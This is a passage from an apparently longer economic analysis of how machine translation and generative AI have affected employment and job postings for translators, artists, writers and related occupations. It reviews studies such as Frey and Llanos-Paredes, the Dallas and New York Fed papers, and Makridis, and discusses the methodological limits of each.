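Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, tried to estimate how many translators the United States would have had without Google Translate. They divided the country into 695 local labour markets and used Google searches to measure interest in Google Translate in each. They compared growth in translators' employment after 2010 between areas that used the tool more and areas that used it less.

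This resembles difference-in-differences, except that every area has some exposure. In simplified form, for local market $m$,

$$\text{Growth in translator jobs}_m = \alpha + \beta \times \text{Growth in use}_m + \varepsilon_m$$

The constant $\alpha$ captures changes that affected translators equally in all areas, so a rate rise could bias $\beta$ only if it hurt translators more in the areas that used Google Translate most. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) used the same kind of comparison for industrial robots, and checked that the areas most exposed after 1990 had not already been on a different path.

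Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), a short news summary, reports the estimate as a 0.71% drop in translator job growth for a slight increase in use. Use was measured by search interest, which has no natural unit, so the total effect is easier to interpret. In an essay on the research, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023.

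The effect on wages seems to have been smaller or shorter-lived. Mindplex reports that translators' pay dipped after Google Translate launched and later recovered, but the Financial Times found that US translators' pay has been falling relative to the national average since about 2010. Both can be right, because a comparison between cities can't detect a fall in rates that affects every city equally.

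The researchers also looked at jobs outside translation. A hotel that once wanted a receptionist who spoke Japanese may now hire one who can translate with a phone. Using millions of job advertisements, they found that areas with heavy use of machine translation had weaker growth in demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Frey notes that the declines were less severe in IT and engineering. The result is more convincing because it holds for all five languages. A change in immigration might explain weaker growth in demand for Spanish, but it would not easily explain the same pattern for German and Japanese.

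### What an instrumental variable has to satisfy

Cities don't adopt Google Translate at random. Residents of a city with a growing immigrant population may search for it more while employers there also hire more interpreters, which would hide some of the tool's harm to translators' employment. A shortage of translators in a city may also lead people to use Google Translate, which would make the tool appear to have caused the shortage.

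An instrumental variable is something that changes how much people use the tool but has no other connection with the outcome. Take an invented case in which a phone company happens to bring fast mobile internet to some cities two years early. Use of Google Translate grows by 10 points more in those cities, and translator employment grows by 7 points less. The estimated effect per point of use is

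$$\beta_{IV} = \frac{-7}{10} = -0.7$$

This estimate uses only the differences in Google Translate use that came from early mobile internet, so it avoids bias from cities adopting the tool for reasons related to translators. It is valid only if early mobile internet clearly raised the use of Google Translate, the cities that got it did not differ in other ways that matter to translators, and it affected translators' jobs only through Google Translate.

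The last requirement is usually the hardest to defend. Fast mobile internet might also let hospitals replace local interpreters with remote ones on video calls. If that accounted for 3 of the 7 points, the true effect of Google Translate would be −0.4. A weak instrument makes such errors worse. If early internet had raised use by only 2 points, the same 3 points would bias the estimate by −1.5.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes report that an instrumental-variable analysis and a series of placebo regressions confirmed the negative relationship. A placebo regression repeats the analysis for an outcome that Google Translate should not affect, such as employment in an unrelated occupation. This works well for detecting an instrument that reflects a weak local economy, but much less well for detecting one that reflects something harmful to translators in particular. That possibility is hard to rule out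 entirely, because most things that speed up the adoption of a translation app, such as better phones or a younger population, also make it easier to buy translation from somewhere else.

### Whether searches capture use by clients

In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes reports objections from Gabriel Fairman, the founder of the translation software company wxrks. Fairman argues that ordinary people search for Google Translate to read a web page, while the companies that buy most translation work do so through vendors and long contracts. Agencies also have their own pools of freelancers and rarely advertise. Fairman sells software to this industry, so he has an interest in the answer, but he is right that a search for Google Translate doesn't mean a translator lost a commission.

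The objection doesn't necessarily mean the estimated harm is too large, though. Suppose half of the variation in searches comes from tourists and students who would never have paid a translator, and their searches are unrelated to translators' jobs. Those searches add noise, so an ordinary regression would estimate only about half of the true effect. A valid instrument also corrects for this.

Comparisons of local labour markets can miss job losses among translators who work for clients elsewhere. If a company in Chicago replaces a translator in Maine with Google Translate, searches for Google Translate rise in Chicago but the job disappears in Maine. Interpreters are more likely to work near their clients, in schools, hospitals and courts, so the local estimates may describe interpreters better than the translators whom machine translation affects most directly.

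The figure of 28,000 has the same weakness as the freelance-platform comparisons. It is too low if low-use cities also lost work, and too high if some of the missing work moved from high-use cities to low-use ones.

### Slower growth and displacement

The 28,000 attributable job losses include jobs that were never created, so the figure is not a count of dismissed translators. Over 13 years, the loss averages a little over 2,000 jobs a year, and many of the people affected would be graduates who chose another career without knowing about the loss.

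Bureau of Labor Statistics figures allow a rough check on the estimate. The bureau counted 58,400 interpreters and translators in 2010 and, according to the trade news site Slator, about 78,300 in 2023, which is growth of 2.3% a year. Adding the estimated 28,000 jobs gives about 106,000, which would have required growth of 4.7% a year. Michigan Public (2024) reports that the occupation grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, or about 4.1% a year. The estimate therefore implies that, without machine translation, the occupation would have grown slightly faster than it did in that decade, even through the pandemic. That is possible, but near the top of what seems believable.

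Fairman also suggests that the jobs may have gone to other countries, which the US data could not show. Offshoring could explain slow growth across the whole country, but it could explain the difference between cities only if it were more common where people use Google Translate most. This is possible, because good internet access makes it easier for a company both to send work abroad and to use Google Translate.

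### Official employment up to 2025

The Bureau publishes two counts, neither of which separates translators from interpreters. One comes from a survey of employers and excludes the self-employed, while the other includes them. The table combines figures from the Bureau's own pages, starting with *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*, with Bureau figures reported by WageDex, Understanding AI and Slator.

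| Year | Employees only | Including the self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25,410 | – |
| 2010 | – | 58,400 |
| 2015 | 49,650 | – |
| 2016 | 51,350 | 68,200 |
| 2018 | 57,140 | – |
| 2019 | 58,870 | – |
| 2021 | 52,170 | 69,400 |
| 2022 | 52,160 | – |
| 2023 | 51,560 | 78,300 |
| 2024 | 53,360 | 75,300 |
| 2025 | 52,060 | 73,900 |

The number of translators working as employees grew by 15% between May 2015 and May 2018, even though Google switched to neural translation and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates for most of that time. Moderate rate rises therefore don't seem to harm translators' employment much, which makes them a weaker alternative explanation for job losses here than in games. The growth also shows that much better machine translation did not immediately reduce the number of salaried translators.

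The Financial Times reports that translators' share of US employment is down almost 20% from its peak, and links the recent decline to newer AI tools. That explanation fits poorly with the employer survey, where almost all of the fall came between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, when the pandemic closed schools, courts and conferences. The survey shows a loss of only 100 jobs between May 2022 and May 2025. Michigan Public warns that changes in the Bureau's methods after 2018 make comparisons across those years less reliable.

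The count that includes freelancers, however, fell by 4,400 between 2023 and 2025. The self-employed made up 32% of the total in 2023 and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 28% in 2025, so their number fell from about 25,000 to about 21,000 while the number of employees hardly changed. Essentially the whole decline was among the self-employed, the group that clients can most easily replace with a language model. But these are rounded estimates from different annual releases, so the drop could partly be noise.

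In data that Slator reported in 2018, the Bureau expected the occupation to grow from 68,200 jobs in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026. Employment was slightly above a straight line between those two figures in 2023, but about 5,000 jobs below it by 2025. The Bureau now projects growth of just 2% over the next ten years, and it expects some of the demand to come from sign-language interpreting, which has little to do with written translation.

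### Vacancies in ten countries

*Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper, used online job vacancies to track demand for language professionals in 10 countries from 2015 to 2019. Neural machine translation arrived during this period. Marques (2023), writing for the company that supplied the data, reports in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* that demand stayed stable. The share of these vacancies that listed AI skills rose from 1.4% to 3.6%.

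Stable demand does not contradict Frey and Llanos-Paredes, because vacancies might have grown without machine translation. The OECD's data also exclude freelance commissions. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* found that Google's switch to neural translation reduced the number of jobs that went to human translators in a large online labour market. In the late 2010s, freelancers seem to have lost work to better machine translation while employers kept advertising for staff.

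### What carries over to large language models

Google Translate's history is good evidence that machine translation can reduce demand for translators even without high interest rates, and that growth in the occupation can hide the loss for years. But the 28,000 missing jobs are not part of the losses since 2022. Nearly all of the period that Frey and Llanos-Paredes studied came before ChatGPT, and translators would still have faced competition from Google Translate if large language models had not existed.

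Google Translate's effect on translators is a poor guide to the size of the effect of language models. Qiao, Rui and Xiong found that freelancers' earnings from translation fell by about 30% after ChatGPT's release, relative to those of freelancers in construction design. This makes language models look far more disruptive than Google Translate, but part of the difference comes from comparing freelance earnings with local employment, which reacts more slowly.

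Language models could also lead clients to stop paying translators to check machine drafts, the work that has kept many of them employed. In the earlier example, 100 translators worked 50% faster but kept their jobs because clients ordered 50% more words. If clients then accept 40% of those words unchecked, only 60 translators have work, and further growth in the number of translated words helps them only if clients still pay for checking. The Financial Times reports that more companies are starting to skip the human check.

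Some translators are better protected from automation than illustrators. Courts and government agencies often require an expert to sign off on a translation, and an error in a contract can be very expensive. An odd-looking drawing on a company blog costs the company almost nothing, so clients may replace illustrators with image generators that are far less reliable than translation software would need to be.

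## Job-posting data

When employers stop replacing artists who leave, they also stop advertising for them, so job postings can show a fall in hiring that layoff counts don't include. The postings also cover the years after ChatGPT's release, which the comparison of local translation markets mostly does not.

### How vacancy datasets are built

Most American studies of job advertisements use data from Lightcast, a company that collects postings from job boards and employers' websites. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, its software has gathered postings from more than 220,000 sites. The company removes duplicates, which make up as much as 80% of what it collects, and assigns each remaining posting an occupation, an employer, a location and a list of skills. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) puts the total at more than 435 million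 US postings since 2010.

Lightcast finds duplicates on different sites by comparing the job title, company and location. It ignores repeats for 60 days and then counts the same job again. Suppose a studio needs one animator and advertises on a new site every week. If the search takes 150 days, the vacancy counts three times, but if it takes 50 days, it counts once. Employers usually fill jobs faster when many people are looking for work, so the number of postings can fall more sharply than the number of vacancies. The method can also undercount vacancies, because a studio that hires three animators under the same title within 60 days may appear to have had only one.

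Some companies also advertise jobs that they never fill. This has little effect on comparisons between occupations if the share of such posts stays the same. But if that share rises from 20% to 40% among design jobs, hires will fall from 800 to 600 per 1,000 posts, with no change in the number of posts.

Liu and Webber (2026) warn in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve Board note, that the mix of jobs employers advertise online probably also differs from year to year, which makes long comparisons difficult. Lightcast reclassifies its entire history of postings every month, so researchers who download the same years at different times may get slightly different counts for an occupation.

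Lightcast reports that since 2013 it has captured, on average, 99.1% as many jobs as JOLTS, the US government's survey of job openings. But it adds that arts and entertainment may be under-represented, because employers in that industry often don't advertise online. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD assessment of four countries, found that Lightcast's data match official figures much better by region than by occupation or industry. The weaker match by occupation is a serious problem for anyone studying one small occupation.

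Job-posting data omit almost all freelance commissions, because most clients contact illustrators directly and Lightcast removes "gig economy" advertisements as spam. Lightcast also assumes that a job is permanent and full-time unless the advertisement indicates otherwise, so a six-month contract at a game studio may count as a permanent post. The data are therefore most useful for game artists, staff designers and in-house writers, and least useful for illustrators and stock photographers.

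### The Dallas Fed's comparison within industries

Dodini and Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, published the evidence that most supports an AI effect on job postings. They used an exposure measure from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The measure combines the tasks listed in O\*NET with records of what people ask Claude to do, and it can be read as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate. The share is nearly 5% for medical records technicians. Software developers and web designers are among the most exposed workers, and editors also score highly.

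In simplified form, the researchers estimated

$$\ln V_{ojt} = \alpha_{oj} + \delta_{jt} + \beta_t E_o + \varepsilon_{ojt}$$

where $V_{ojt}$ is the number of postings for occupation $o$ in industry $j$ in quarter $t$, and $E_o$ is the occupation's exposure. As in the earlier regression, $\alpha_{oj}$ accounts for permanent differences, but $\delta_{jt}$ now accounts for anything that changes all of one industry's postings by the same proportion in a given quarter. The coefficient $\beta_t$ measures how much worse the exposed occupations did than others in the same industry.

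For each additional 10 percentage points in an occupation's share of automatable tasks, Texan job postings were 5% lower by the end of 2023 and about 8% lower by the first quarter of 2025. If the relationship holds over that range, an occupation with 40% of its tasks automatable would by then have lost about 22% of its postings relative to one with 10% ($0.92^3 \approx 0.78$). Results for the whole United States were similar.

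To see why the industry term matters, suppose higher interest rates halve all hiring at game companies but don't affect hiring at hospitals, while AI reduces postings for exposed jobs by 8% everywhere.

| | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Game companies, before | 1,000 | 200 |
| Game companies, after | 460 | 100 |
| Hospitals, before | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hospitals, after | 184 | 1,000 |

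In the two industries combined, postings for exposed jobs fall from 1,200 to 644 and postings for other jobs fall from 1,200 to 1,100. Postings for exposed jobs seem to have fallen 41% relative to the others, mainly because most of the exposed jobs were at game companies. Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs within each industry gives the correct figure of 8%.

Like a comparison within firms, this one fails if expensive credit leads employers to cut the exposed jobs first. Section 174 causes a similar problem because it raised the cost of developers, who are among the most exposed workers, in every industry. But the tax change can't easily explain why postings at exposed firms were still down in early 2026, after Congress had restored the deduction. The industry term $\delta_{jt}$ also absorbs any loss that AI causes indirectly by drawing investment away from a whole industry.

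Dodini and Smith then followed companies that advertised throughout the period, to check whether the fall came from older firms closing or from new firms that need fewer people. Companies with more exposed jobs reduced their postings by 5% to 6% by mid-2024 and by 8% to 9% by early 2026. They also shifted their remaining postings towards less automatable jobs. That shift is better evidence of substitution than the fall in postings alone, because a firm that is just short of money has no obvious reason to change the kind of worker it wants. But the shift could still reflect over-hiring of developers during the pandemic.

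### Why the New York Fed reached a different conclusion

Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa used the same Lightcast data and Anthropic measure in their May 2026 post for Liberty Street Economics, but they found little sign of a distinct AI effect. They compared occupations with an exposure score of at least 0.2 with all others from 2018 to 2025. The gap in postings between the two groups opened before 2022 and stopped widening after 2023, with no clear extra break after ChatGPT's release.

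The Dallas researchers got similar results nationally, so the difference between Texas and the rest of the country can't explain the disagreement. A more likely reason is that the New York comparison removed changes common to the whole economy but not those specific to an industry. Many exposed jobs are in technology, finance and professional services. If hiring there boomed and then slumped for reasons unrelated to AI, the New York estimates include that slump, while the Dallas estimates largely exclude it.

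This could also explain why one gap kept growing while the other levelled off. Suppose hiring in the industries with many exposed jobs was 10% below that in other industries at the end of 2023, but only 7% below by early 2025. Combining this with the Dallas estimates gives

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.86 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.92 \times 0.93 \approx 0.86$$

The overall gap stays at about 14%, although the part of it within industries has grown. The 10% and 7% are invented figures. Neither study publishes the breakdown needed to test this explanation.

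The two conclusions are also closer than they appear. Dodini and Smith calculate that exposure to AI reduced total postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. An effect of that size could be real without being the main cause of the hiring slowdown, which is roughly the New York researchers' position. The Dallas study is more convincing about the size of the effect because it accounts for industry slumps. But the early decline in the New York data is still a good reason not to attribute every loss after November 2022 to ChatGPT.

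They also looked for a shift away from junior workers and found no clear change in the balance between junior and senior postings within highly exposed occupations. However, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that junior vacancies for software developers fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones, while mechanical engineering had no such fall.

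This disagreement may come partly from different definitions of "junior". The New York researchers used Lightcast's label, which depends on explicit wording about seniority in the advertisement. Westby and colleagues used the years of experience required, and found that employers mostly asked for more experience under the same job titles. An advertisement for a "junior developer" that now requires five years' experience could keep Lightcast's junior label but would no longer be open to a graduate.

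### Firms that adopt AI and jobs that people can do remotely

If AI were reducing hiring overall, one might expect postings to fall most at companies that use it. Liu and Webber tested this with Lightcast data from September 2023 to November 2025. Industries where more firms reported using AI did not post fewer jobs afterwards, and neither did individual firms that had previously advertised for workers with AI skills. In some estimates, those firms' postings rose slightly.

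Liu and Webber do not attribute those rises to AI, since growing firms may be more likely to invest in it. Their study also starts ten months after ChatGPT's release, so it misses some of the period in which the Dallas gap opened. Only 5.5% of firms advertised for AI skills in 2025. A design agency whose staff use Midjourney every day would count as a non-adopter if it had never advertised for machine-learning experience.

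Because the study measures total postings, it can't rule out losses in particular occupations. A publisher might advertise for two fewer illustrators and two more salespeople, leaving its total unchanged. Liu and Webber point out that other hiring must have offset any large losses of this kind.

Remote work is a harder problem for all these studies. Computer-based jobs are both easy to do from home and exposed to AI. Many employers expanded remote hiring during the pandemic and later cut back, and remote jobs are easier to move abroad. Comparing occupations within an industry doesn't remove either effect, because a publisher's copywriters can work from home but its warehouse staff can't.

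Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine AI models rate how exposed each kind of work was to AI, then compared the ratings with official counts of British online job advertisements up to mid-2026. After 2022, new postings fell by about 13% in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, relative to one a quarter of the way up. When they allowed postings for remote-friendly jobs to follow a separate trend, the relative fall became a relative rise of about 10%, which could easily be due to chance.

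AI may still have had an effect despite that result. Exposure and suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.82, so very few occupations are high on one and low on the other, and controlling for remote work may remove much of any true AI effect. The estimate also depends on which AI model rated the jobs' exposure. With the remote-work control, ratings from seven of the nine models gave a clear rise in postings for exposed jobs, and ratings from the other two gave a small fall. The British data can't show which cause was responsible, and the same doubt applies to the Dallas estimates.

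### What these studies miss about artists

Like the older indices, Anthropic's exposure measure does not account for image generators. Records of Claude's use do not show when someone generates a book cover in Midjourney, so the Dallas and New York studies may have counted illustrators among the less exposed workers.

The measure is better suited to writers and editors, whose work is text. The published estimates, though, are averages over hundreds of occupations, most outside the creative industries, so they give no separate figure for copywriters. They do make it more plausible that AI reduced hiring of staff copywriters.

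### Adobe's rise in creative postings

Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports that US postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, from roughly 10,500 to 11,300. Adobe interprets its findings to mean that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing creative workers. It has a commercial interest in that interpretation because it sells AI image tools to those workers and their employers.

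A larger problem is that the September and April figures come from different sources. In September, Adobe used postings from the job site Indeed and from Behance and Dribbble, two sites where designers show their work. A policy change at Indeed forced Adobe to find another source, so the April figures come from the data company Revelio Labs. The 8% difference could easily come from this change. It could also be seasonal, since one wave is from autumn and the other from spring.

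The share of postings that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%. Given the totals, this implies that these postings increased from about 1,050 to 1,700, while the rest increased only from about 9,450 to 9,600. Most of the reported growth was in jobs that asked for AI skills. If this pattern is real, creative employment could grow even as designers who avoid AI find fewer openings.

But two waves can't establish a trend, as Adobe acknowledges. Both also come about three years after image generators became widely available. If postings for illustrators had fallen by 30% by 2025 and then recovered by 8%, Adobe's comparison would show only the recovery.

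*Demand for Creativity and AI Skills in the Post-ChatGPT Labour Market* (Wang, Baksy and colleagues, 2025), a much larger British study, analysed 168 million job advertisements from 2016 to 2024. It found that occupations and places with more demand for AI skills also had more demand for creativity, and that this correlation strengthened after ChatGPT's release. Hasan Bakhshi, one of the researchers, concluded in Creative PEC's *New Research Shows AI is Increasing – Not Reducing – Demand for Creativity* (2025) that "the net effect has been positive".

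That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The study measures whether employers ask for creativity as a skill, which they may do when advertising for a sales manager, and it does not count creative jobs. If an agency stopped hiring illustrators and started asking its account managers to be creative, demand for creativity would appear to rise. Bakhshi, in *Creativity and AI skill demand in the post-ChatGPT labour market*, reports a similar link in data up to November 2025, but that study also measures demand for skills rather than the number of creative jobs.

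### Job titles with different exposure

The most detailed figures for creative occupations come from the website Bloomberry. Its *What impact is AI having on the job market?* sorts 180 million postings from companies' own websites worldwide into 650 job titles. Total postings fell by 8% between January–October 2024 and the same months of 2025. The right-hand column below shows each title's change divided by that overall fall.

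| Job title or level | Change in postings, 2025 | Relative to all postings |
|---|---|---|
| Computer graphic artists | −33% | −27% |
| Writers | −28% | −22% |
| Photographers | −28% | −22% |
| Journalists and reporters | −22% | −15% |
| Corporate compliance specialists | −29% | −23% |
| Sustainability specialists | −28% | −22% |
| All staff below manager level | −9% | −1% |
| Directors and above | −1.7% | +7% |

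The category "computer graphic artists" includes 3D, technical and visual-effects artists, so it is the closest match to game artists. Their postings had already fallen by 12% in 2024 and are now about 41% below the 2023 level. Postings for creative directors, creative producers and graphic designers did much better. Bloomberry concludes that AI is replacing people who execute creative work but not those who direct it.

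Postings for compliance and sustainability specialists fell just as steeply, and that fall probably had little to do with AI. Bloomberry attributes it to weaker regulation in the United States. A large fall relative to other jobs therefore isn't enough to identify AI as the cause.

Senior jobs held up better than junior ones across the whole dataset, including in fields unrelated to art, so creative directors might have done better than artists even if image generators hadn't existed. But seniority can't explain most of the drop in artist postings, since postings for all staff below manager level fell by only 9%.

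Graphic designers lost fewer postings than 3D artists, which is puzzling if AI was the main cause. By 2025, image generators could produce a simple poster or social-media graphic far more easily than a 3D character that works in a game. Slumps in games and film would better explain the difference, because 3D and visual-effects artists depend heavily on those industries, while companies of every kind employ graphic designers. Bloomberry suggests that designers may also do more work that AI can't replace, such as interpreting clients' comments.

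The figures for writers fit an AI explanation better. Writers work in many industries, so a slump in one of them is less likely to explain a 28% fall in postings, and freelance platforms had a similar loss in the kind of work that ChatGPT does well. But the category combines copywriters, copy editors and technical writers, and many of their employers depend on advertising or technology spending. Offshoring is a weaker explanation here than in American data because the postings are global. Work that moved from New York to Manila should still appear if the dataset covers employers in both places.

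### The missing estimates

No published study appears to estimate AI's causal effect on job postings specifically for illustrators, graphic designers, translators or game artists. The available figures are either average effects across all occupations or trends in creative job titles, with no credible estimate of how those trends would have looked without AI.

Continuous data on translator vacancies is hard to find. The trade publication Slator published an index of hiring in the language industry for four years before discontinuing it, according to Slator's *Language Industry Careers* page. The index rose by 6.6 points in November 2022 and fell by three in December, so its ordinary monthly swings would probably have hidden any immediate effect of ChatGPT.

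General labour-market indices don't show whether AI caused job losses in creative industries. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, put US postings in June 2026 at 101% of their February 2020 level, and software development postings at about 73%. The software figure gives a rough baseline for programmers at a game studio, but a similar fall in postings for the studio's artists could be due to AI, the slump in games or both.

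A better test for game artists would compare postings for different roles at the same studios. Image generators could help with concept art from 2022, but were of little use at first for sound design or complex animation. If studios cut postings for concept artists much more than for sound designers after summer 2022, a shortage of money alone would be a less convincing explanation. Programmers are a poor comparison group, particularly after 2024, because AI tools can also help with coding.

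The numbers would be small, though. A medium-sized studio may advertise for two or three concept artists a year, and many artists find work through personal contacts or short contracts that Lightcast doesn't capture. Studios also hire for different roles at different stages of a game's development, usually starting with concept artists and a few others. A studio that cancels its next project because of high interest rates would stop looking for concept artists while still hiring people to finish the current game, and its postings would look as though AI had replaced the artists.

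## Official statistics on employment and earnings

Job postings show how many people employers want to hire, but not how many artists have work or what they earn. Governments measure both, through payroll records and surveys of employers and households. These figures show no clear fall in artists' pay, and the evidence on employment is mixed. But they would probably not show a loss of a few percent in a small occupation.

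### US artists from 2017 to 2024

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) tests whether the artists most exposed to language models did worse than other artists after ChatGPT's release. The study covers 2017 to 2024 and appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026.

The exposure scores come from the Eloundou index, which was built for language models. Makridis lists several of the scores in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article for the polling company Gallup.

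| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors, disc jockeys | about 0.50 |
| Craft artists, choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

For each year, Makridis estimated how strongly an occupation's pay or employment depended on its score. For example, if the estimate for pay in 2023 had been −0.10, composers' pay would have fallen by about 6% relative to dancers', because their scores differ by 0.66.

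Makridis took pay and payroll employment from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of employers. Pay did slightly better in the more exposed occupations, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Employment in those occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in only some versions of the analysis. The survey's estimates are slow to show changes because each one combines three years of responses. Only about half of the responses behind the May 2024 figures were collected after ChatGPT's release. If an occupation had lost 10% of its jobs immediately after the release, those figures might have shown a fall closer to 5%.

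The employer survey also leaves out the self-employed, so Makridis repeated the analysis with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. Artists in more exposed occupations had modestly higher earnings in 2023 but lost some of that gain in 2024. Their hours rose more clearly, starting in 2022, and stayed higher through 2024.

ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused the first part of that rise, because the survey asks people about the previous 12 months, and almost all the work they reported in 2022 took place before ChatGPT existed. Longer hours also don't necessarily mean workers are better off, since hourly pay can fall even when earnings are steady. For example, if hours rise by 5% and earnings by 2%, hourly pay falls by about 3%.

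Neither survey records who uses AI, so Makridis used the Gallup Panel, which has asked workers about it since 2023. About one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with about one in five workers overall, and artists were more likely than others to use it to generate ideas. When the same people began to use AI, their job satisfaction and burnout changed little on average. These findings fit the view that AI mostly helps artists with the early stages of their work. But the answers come from people who still have artistic jobs, and they don't show whether clients have stopped hiring artists.

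The comparison group is another difficulty, because many of the least exposed artists are performers, whose work collapsed during the lockdowns and returned when theatres reopened. That recovery could make employment in the exposed occupations look weak by comparison in 2023 even if AI had no effect. The actors' strike would have had the opposite effect, because it reduced work in an occupation with a low exposure score.

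In *Post-ChatGPT*, a W. P. Carey School of Business article about the research, Makridis called the findings "somewhat positive" but added that the standard errors were high and that the data cover only the early days of generative AI. That seems a fair reading for artists as a whole, though it is less clear what the results mean for illustrators.

### Whether the index suits visual artists

Because the index leaves out image generators, the harm they do to illustrators can make exposure to AI look helpful. In an example with three occupations of equal size, composers have a score of 0.70, dancers 0.04, and illustrators an invented score of 0.30. If image generators cost illustrators 10% of their jobs and nothing else changes, the best-fitting line relating job change to exposure score slopes slightly upward. It implies that composers did about 1.4 percentage points better than dancers because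 of their higher exposure.

Makridis's ranking places animators above craft artists, as an index of image generation probably would. But it rates composers as the most exposed of the artists listed, even though good music generators became widely available only around the end of 2023. For most of the study period, composers faced less capable tools than illustrators did.

An occupation with a low exposure score can also lose customers to AI. Vu and Laghaei (2026), in *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, calculated that 36% of workers in Canada's creative sector were in jobs with high exposure to AI and little scope for AI to assist them, compared with 29% of the whole workforce. They concluded that the larger threat comes from people outside the creative occupations who use AI for creative tasks. For example, a restaurant owner might generate a menu illustration instead of hiring an illustrator.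 The exposure score misses this loss because it is based only on the illustrator's own tasks. They did not estimate how many jobs have been lost this way, so their explanation is plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is.

The data also end too early to settle the question, before ChatGPT got an improved image generator in March 2025 and before much of the period when the gap on Upwork widened.

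### Film, publishing and broadcasting

Payroll records cover nearly all employees, so they have much less sampling error than surveys. Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, used US records from unemployment insurance to follow film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting. All three researchers are economists or statisticians at the US Copyright Office. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2024, employment in these industries fell by 6.0% on average, while it rose by 3.9% in all other industries. The relative fall was therefore

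$$\frac{0.940}{1.039} - 1 \approx -9.5\%$$

The researchers also ran a difference-in-differences regression, which estimated a loss of 1,432 workers per industry in each state. That figure is less reliable than the percentages because the regression compares numbers of workers in industries of very different sizes. If film and a much larger industry both grew by 3.9%, the regression would still show a loss of film workers.

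The evidence for parallel trends is not very strong either. A test for different trends before 2023 gave a p-value of 0.089, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level but is at the 10% level. Palmedo and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish that generative AI caused the decline, and they note that these industries may have recovered from the pandemic differently from others.

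The 2023 strikes are an obvious alternative explanation. Many screenwriters are contractors who never appeared in the payroll data, but crews and office staff did. When Palmedo and colleagues left out New York and California for the second and third quarters of 2023, the estimates hardly changed. This check does not fully rule out the strikes, because the actors stayed on strike until November and other states also host productions. By the end of 2024, the strikes had been over for a year, so they could explain the remaining gap only if studios were still making fewer films and series than before.

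Software publishers are a bigger problem because the official industry code for publishing combines them with publishers of books, newspapers and magazines. Many game companies are also counted as software publishers. If software publishers employed 60 of every 100 people in the category and cut a tenth of them, employment in publishing would fall by 6% even if no editor lost a job. Higher interest rates, the pandemic hiring boom and the change in how research spending is taxed could all have led to such cuts. AI could also have contributed by taking over some programming, but those would not be losses of writing or illustration jobs.

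Combining newspapers and software companies could even make their earlier employment trends look closer to the rest of the economy's than they were. Newspapers had been losing staff for many years before ChatGPT, while software companies were growing. Their combined employment might have followed the rest of the economy until software hiring slowed and the older decline in newspapers became visible.

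Much creative work falls outside the study. Palmedo and colleagues left out two broad industry codes because they could not separate the creative businesses from the rest. One covers design firms, translation agencies and photography studios, but also law firms and management consultants. The other covers both independent artists and spectator sports. The results therefore cover a good part of the games industry but very few employers of illustrators, translators or photographers, and no freelancers.

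The study's main analysis instead examines whether employment is higher in cities where information-sector companies advertise more jobs that require AI skills. The table shows how many more or fewer people in each group worked in the three industries when the number of such advertisements rose from two to three.

| Workers | 2018–2022 | 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +3.6 | +3.3 |
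| High school diploma only | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Men | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Women | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Aged 22 to 24 | −3.7 | −4.6 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| Aged 55 to 64 | −1.7 | −1.2 |

Palmedo and colleagues describe the pattern as more polarised after late 2022, but in these combined figures the gaps by education and sex narrowed slightly. The association worsened for the youngest workers, but the change is only slightly larger than its margin of uncertainty. Nearly all the differences existed before generative AI became widely available, so it can't have created them. They may exist because cities with many AI jobs attract graduates in their thirties.

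The results for individual industries also fit a simple AI explanation poorly. After 2022, the association became less favourable in film and sound recording for every level of education, but more favourable in publishing. The opposite would be more likely if language models were mainly replacing people who write and edit text. However, the strikes disrupted film, and software companies may account for the improvement in publishing.

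### How a null result can hide a real loss

A null result is an estimate that researchers can't distinguish from zero. The true effect may be close to zero, or the sample may be too small to detect it.

Imagine an occupation of 250,000 people and a survey that reaches a random 1% of the population, which is roughly the share in the public files of the American Community Survey. The survey will include about 2,500 people from the occupation. By chance alone, that number typically varies by its square root, which is 50. If AI then eliminates 3% of the jobs, the next survey should include 75 fewer people. But the change between two years contains the sampling error of both:

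$$\sqrt{2{,}500 + 2{,}425} \approx 70$$

The expected fall of 75 is barely larger than the typical random change. Researchers normally call a change significant only if it is at least 1.96 times the sampling error, which here means about 138 people in the sample, or 5.5% of the occupation. The survey would detect the true loss of 7,500 jobs less than one time in five.

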